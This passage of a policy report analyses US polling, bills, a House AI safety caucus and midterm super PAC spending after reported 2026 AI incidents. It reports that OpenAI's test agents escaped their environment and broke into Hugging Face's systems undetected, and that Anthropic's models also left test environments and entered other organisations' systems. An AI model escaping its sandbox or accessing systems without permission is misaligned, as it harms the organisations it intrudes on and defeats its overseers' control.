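Another bill suggests that Congress could require testing but assign it to an agency other than CAISI. On 10 November, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them, for a review of up to 30 days that the government could extend by another 30. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the NSA would conduct the reviews. Legislators who want government testing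 therefore do not necessarily support CAISI, and the NSA has a larger budget and established supporters in both parties.

Any of these bills would also face a possible veto from President Trump, who has encouraged companies to police themselves. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With the majorities reported so far, Democrats voting together would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override one.

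## Public opinion and legislation after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Any federal bill to strengthen AI testing will need Republican votes, and real incidents looked more likely than another technical report to win some of them.

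Comparing opinion and politics before and after July is a weak test of the incidents' effect, because the news reached the whole country and left no unaffected group of Americans to compare with. Other events in the same months may also have affected opinion and politics. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development.

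### The same questions before and after

Polls are most useful for tracking changes in opinion when one pollster asks the same question twice. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, the figure was 64%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The gap is more likely due to differences in the pollsters' samples and wording than to the incidents having calmed people down.

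Reuters/Ipsos did repeat a question about almost exactly the danger that the incidents seemed to illustrate. In early October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that this was roughly the same share as in August 2025. If each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the change between them would be:

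√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A small rise could therefore have gone undetected, though probably not a large one. The same calculation applies to another Reuters/Ipsos question, on whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. That increase is within the margin of error, and the August poll was also taken after the break-in at Hugging Face.

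Other polls found large changes in one party but not the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Because the comparison starts in 2023, it can't show how much of the increase among liberals came after July. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) is more helpful on timing because Pew has asked the same question every year.

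| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% |

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans concerned about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but Democrats went from being less concerned than Republicans to more concerned. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14. The incidents can't have caused this, because Pew ran its last survey in June, before they happened.

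The change of president in January 2025 may partly explain this. President Trump champions AI, which gives his supporters a reason to like it and his opponents a reason to distrust it. But concern among Republicans had begun to fall before he took office, so the change of president can't explain everything.

Polls show that most Americans were already worried about AI before the incidents. They don't show a sudden jump in worry after July, though the incidents may still have affected opinion. Opinion had also started to divide by party before the incidents gave people a new reason to agree across party lines.

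### What Republicans and Democrats both support

Majorities in both parties still favour more regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely Georgia voters in October on whether the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than letting companies regulate themselves. In mid-September, Politico asked 2,064 adults about pausing AI development, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) measured how serious people think the risks are, as did an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

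| Poll and position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia: government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
| Politico: pause development (by 2024 presidential vote) | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov: AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

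Republicans who don't find the risks very serious must make up a good part of the 61% who want stricter regulation. They may have other reasons for wanting it, such as jobs, or may just like the idea of some rules. Their support also shrinks when they are asked about a costly policy such as a pause. Support for a bill to fund government testing probably falls between the two, since the bill is more specific than "regulation" and much milder than a pause.

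Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. The Georgia question contrasted government regulation with self-regulation by companies, which few people trust. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted companies and the government to share the job of regulating AI. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. CBS also found that views on AI didn't closely follow party, while YouGov found a 24-point partisan gap on serious risks. Both findings can be right, because the size of the gap depends on the question.

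Pollsters disagree about whether either party has an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage in September, while the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had one. The AP-NORC finding is better news for a measure that needs votes from both parties, because once voters link an issue with one party, the other has less to gain from working on it.

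### How much voters care

Voters can support a measure and still give it almost no weight when they choose a candidate. The clearest evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, just before the incidents, which Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

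This means only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. This figure is rough because of rounding, but most of the people who ranked AI highly were probably thinking about something other than extinction.

AI seems to have mattered more to voters by November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders of a new congressional caucus on AI safety cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue. That standard is easier to meet than Jain's, which counted only voters' top two issues, so comparing the two polls can't show how much AI's importance to voters rose.

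When voters had a chance to act on their views, they mostly acted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Opposition to data centres also helped shape several important races, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

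Campbell's research on who defends government programmes suggests that voters would organise around data centres, which are large and local and can raise electricity bills, before they organised around a testing institute. In the Georgia poll, opponents of data centres mainly cited the environment, water and electricity use, and the lives of people nearby. A zoning law could satisfy these voters, and few of them would have reason to change their views if Congress closed CAISI.

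### What else changed in 2026

Even if concern did rise after July, several other causes could explain it:

- **Jobs.** Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's June survey, 75% of Democrats expected fewer jobs, compared with 58% in 2024, while Republicans barely moved (70% to 68%).
- **A trend that was already under way.** Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that more Americans had come to see AI as doing more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.
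- **The environment.** According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from about half in 2025.
- **Warnings from the industry.** In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slower pace. Politico ran its poll a few days earlier, just as warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines, so its figure for a pause may reflect those warnings more than the break-ins.
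- **Better models.** People could see for themselves that AI had become more capable. This cause is especially hard to separate from the incidents, because weaker models couldn't have carried them out.

Pollsters could have separated some of these causes by asking about several risks before and after July. If the break-ins had changed minds, fear of AI hacking should have risen more than fear of job losses. In October, 73% of Americans, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of widespread job losses. This gap is consistent with the break-ins having changed minds, but the October figures alone don't show which fear had grown.

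Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control who sees which message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. People were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

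This is useful for building a broad coalition because it suggests that talk of catastrophe doesn't drive away people who care more about scams or bias. But most voters in 2026 were already concerned about AI, and few of them ranked it above other issues. A more relevant experiment would test whether a message makes people more likely to vote for a candidate who supports AI testing, or to give up something else to pay for that testing.

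### What politicians did

Politicians reacted more visibly than voters. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote in a letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of AI agents to wreak havoc, and that industry-led tests weren't enough.

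Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incidents gave them a new argument for a bill they already supported. Other members also used the incidents to argue for their bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted one that would require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down.

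Republican leaders were less eager to act. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

At the end of September, Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to safety principles that include working with independent auditors to check whether their AI systems do what their designers intend. The accord states no consequences for companies that fail to comply. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll taken over the following six days, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration hadn't taken AI risks seriously enough or at all. Without an earlier result for the same question, we can't tell whether the accord reassured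 anyone.

Binding rules came from the states, but the best-known state laws predate the incidents. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before July 2026. The break-ins did not prompt these laws but may make them harder to repeal.

The clearest new sign of cooperation in Congress came after the election, when 26 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are co-chairs. In their press release, they cited the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for Congress to act. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that Whitesides wants the group to be "a conduit" that refines bills and gets them to the House floor. The caucus also plans to bring developers, independent experts and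 officials together to brief members after serious incidents.

Seven of the 26 founders are Republicans. Smalley calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI, which is fair, because joining risked annoying the president. But the seven were only about 3% of House Republicans at the time, and the 19 Democrats were about 9% of House Democrats. A congressional caucus is also an informal group that can't pass a bill or spend public money, and joining one commits a member to very little.

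| Kind of response | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Statements | Hawley and Blumenthal's letter; the launch of the House caucus |
| Voluntary promises | The White House accord with six companies |
| Votes | Ballot measures against data centres; no vote in the House on AI before the election |
| Laws | No federal AI safety law before the election; the main state laws were already in place |
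| Money | A stopgap that generally kept agencies at the previous year's level, $10 million for CAISI |

So far, the incidents have changed what politicians talk about more than what the government does. The response is strongest in the rows for actions that are easiest for politicians to take. This may partly be because Congress has had only four months to act, and members were away for much of that time. Statements can also be a necessary step towards a law.

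### What the campaign money achieved

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

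NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million, but that figure covers just House and Senate races. The networks also spent elsewhere, including over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which may explain part of the difference.

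Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, compared with 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided. Leading the Future's win rate is much higher, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates were certain to win anyway, for example, it won only three of the other ten races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. The original article, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), describes the groups as changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

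The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, perhaps as a warning to other politicians, but the winner did not share its views either.

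The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. After OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million, and in October a major Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. It spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. Because Democrats did well across the country, these defeats are weak evidence of how AI money affected the races. But they make it harder to build support in both parties, because Republicans who lost their seats can't sponsor bills.

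Leading the Future's spending didn't reliably bring candidates into agreement with its funders either. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main people it supported, called for federal guardrails.

Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a broad AI law in Colorado, win seats in the House. Both are Democrats, so they add knowledge and energy to a side that already had most of the votes. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so a network needs far fewer allies to stop a bill than to pass one.

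### Why some events change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect politics, the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The harm must also fall, or be able to fall, on a particular place or group of people.

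Such an event can change policy in stages. News coverage draws attention to a problem that specialists had been discussing for years. People who already wanted a change can then say the event proves them right, while defenders of existing policy have to explain why it happened. New groups join the argument, and legislators who had ignored a bill may take it up. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is the standard example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill.

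Birkland also found that events of similar size can have very different effects. After each earthquake in the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers put forward proposals. No comparable group worked on hurricanes for much of the period he studied, and hurricanes did less to change preparedness policy. The accident at Three Mile Island mostly hardened a dispute between two sides that were already organised.

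The AI incidents meet most of the definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and unusual, and they suggested that AI could cause more harm than it had in these cases. AI safety also had researchers, campaign groups and draft bills ready, so members of Congress could respond quickly. But the break-in at Hugging Face produced no images of victims comparable to the television footage of seabirds killed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Three Mile Island may be the closest parallel because the debate over nuclear power, like the one over AI, had organised and well-funded groups on both sides.

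Solender lists bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that Congress passed after recent crises. Those laws followed a pandemic and an attack on the Capitol, which were far larger shocks than break-ins during tests. The list leaves out crises that produced no law, so it can't show how often a crisis leads to one.

### A lucky escape or a warning

Most people who imagine an AI catastrophe imagine something worse than a break-in at one company. By that standard, the incidents were near misses, and psychologists have found that near misses can make people either more or less careful.

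In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The lucky manager's ratings were much closer to the successful manager's than to the failed manager's. In another experiment, people who knew that earlier missions had come through a similar danger unharmed were more willing to take the risk themselves.

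Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. In situations such as an approaching hurricane, people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took fewer precautions. When the description included a detail showing how easily someone could have been hurt, people saw a disaster that almost happened, and the complacency disappeared or reversed.

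The first reading is dangerous because most near misses end well even when the risk is serious. Suppose each escape by an AI agent has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that ten escapes all end without one is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

After ten escapes, most observers would have seen ten harmless outcomes and might feel safer, even though each escape added to the danger. Nuclear regulators try to avoid this mistake by estimating how close each event came to disaster, whatever the outcome.

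Politicians disagreed about whether the AI incidents were warnings of something worse. Hawley, Blumenthal and the founders of the House caucus thought they were, while Trump dismissed the larger fears and Johnson worried more about stifling innovation. Most of the public seems closer to the first group, at least on hacking, but the October poll asked about risk in general, not about what had nearly happened in July. People might also expect AI to break into computers often but never do anything worse. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, well below the 73% for hacking.

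Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could truthfully tell one group that the companies found the break-ins and took steps to contain them, and another group that neither company noticed at first. If the second group wanted more testing, and Republicans responded as strongly as Democrats, supporters would know that the way they describe an incident matters. They would still have to avoid claiming that a catastrophe had been close, because nobody knows how close it was.

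### How long alarm lasts

Alarm after a disaster often fades, as it did in New Orleans in the years after Hurricane Katrina. The polls on AI were taken at most a few months after the incidents, many of them in the weeks when warnings from the industry filled the news, so they can't show whether alarm about AI will fade too.

Some of the concern about AI may last longer, because it predates the incidents. About the same share of voters thought AI could get out of control before the incidents as after. The attention that led members of Congress to sign letters and join a caucus may fade. It peaked in September, and the House then recessed for six weeks.

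A law can stay in force after the public concern that led to it has faded. The Oil Pollution Act, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, still applies, although few Americans now think about the spill. Annual appropriations must be renewed, so if Congress funds a testing institute because of public alarm, it will review that funding after the alarm has passed. Better testing should also lead to fewer incidents, and each year with few incidents would weaken an argument for funding that relies on alarm.
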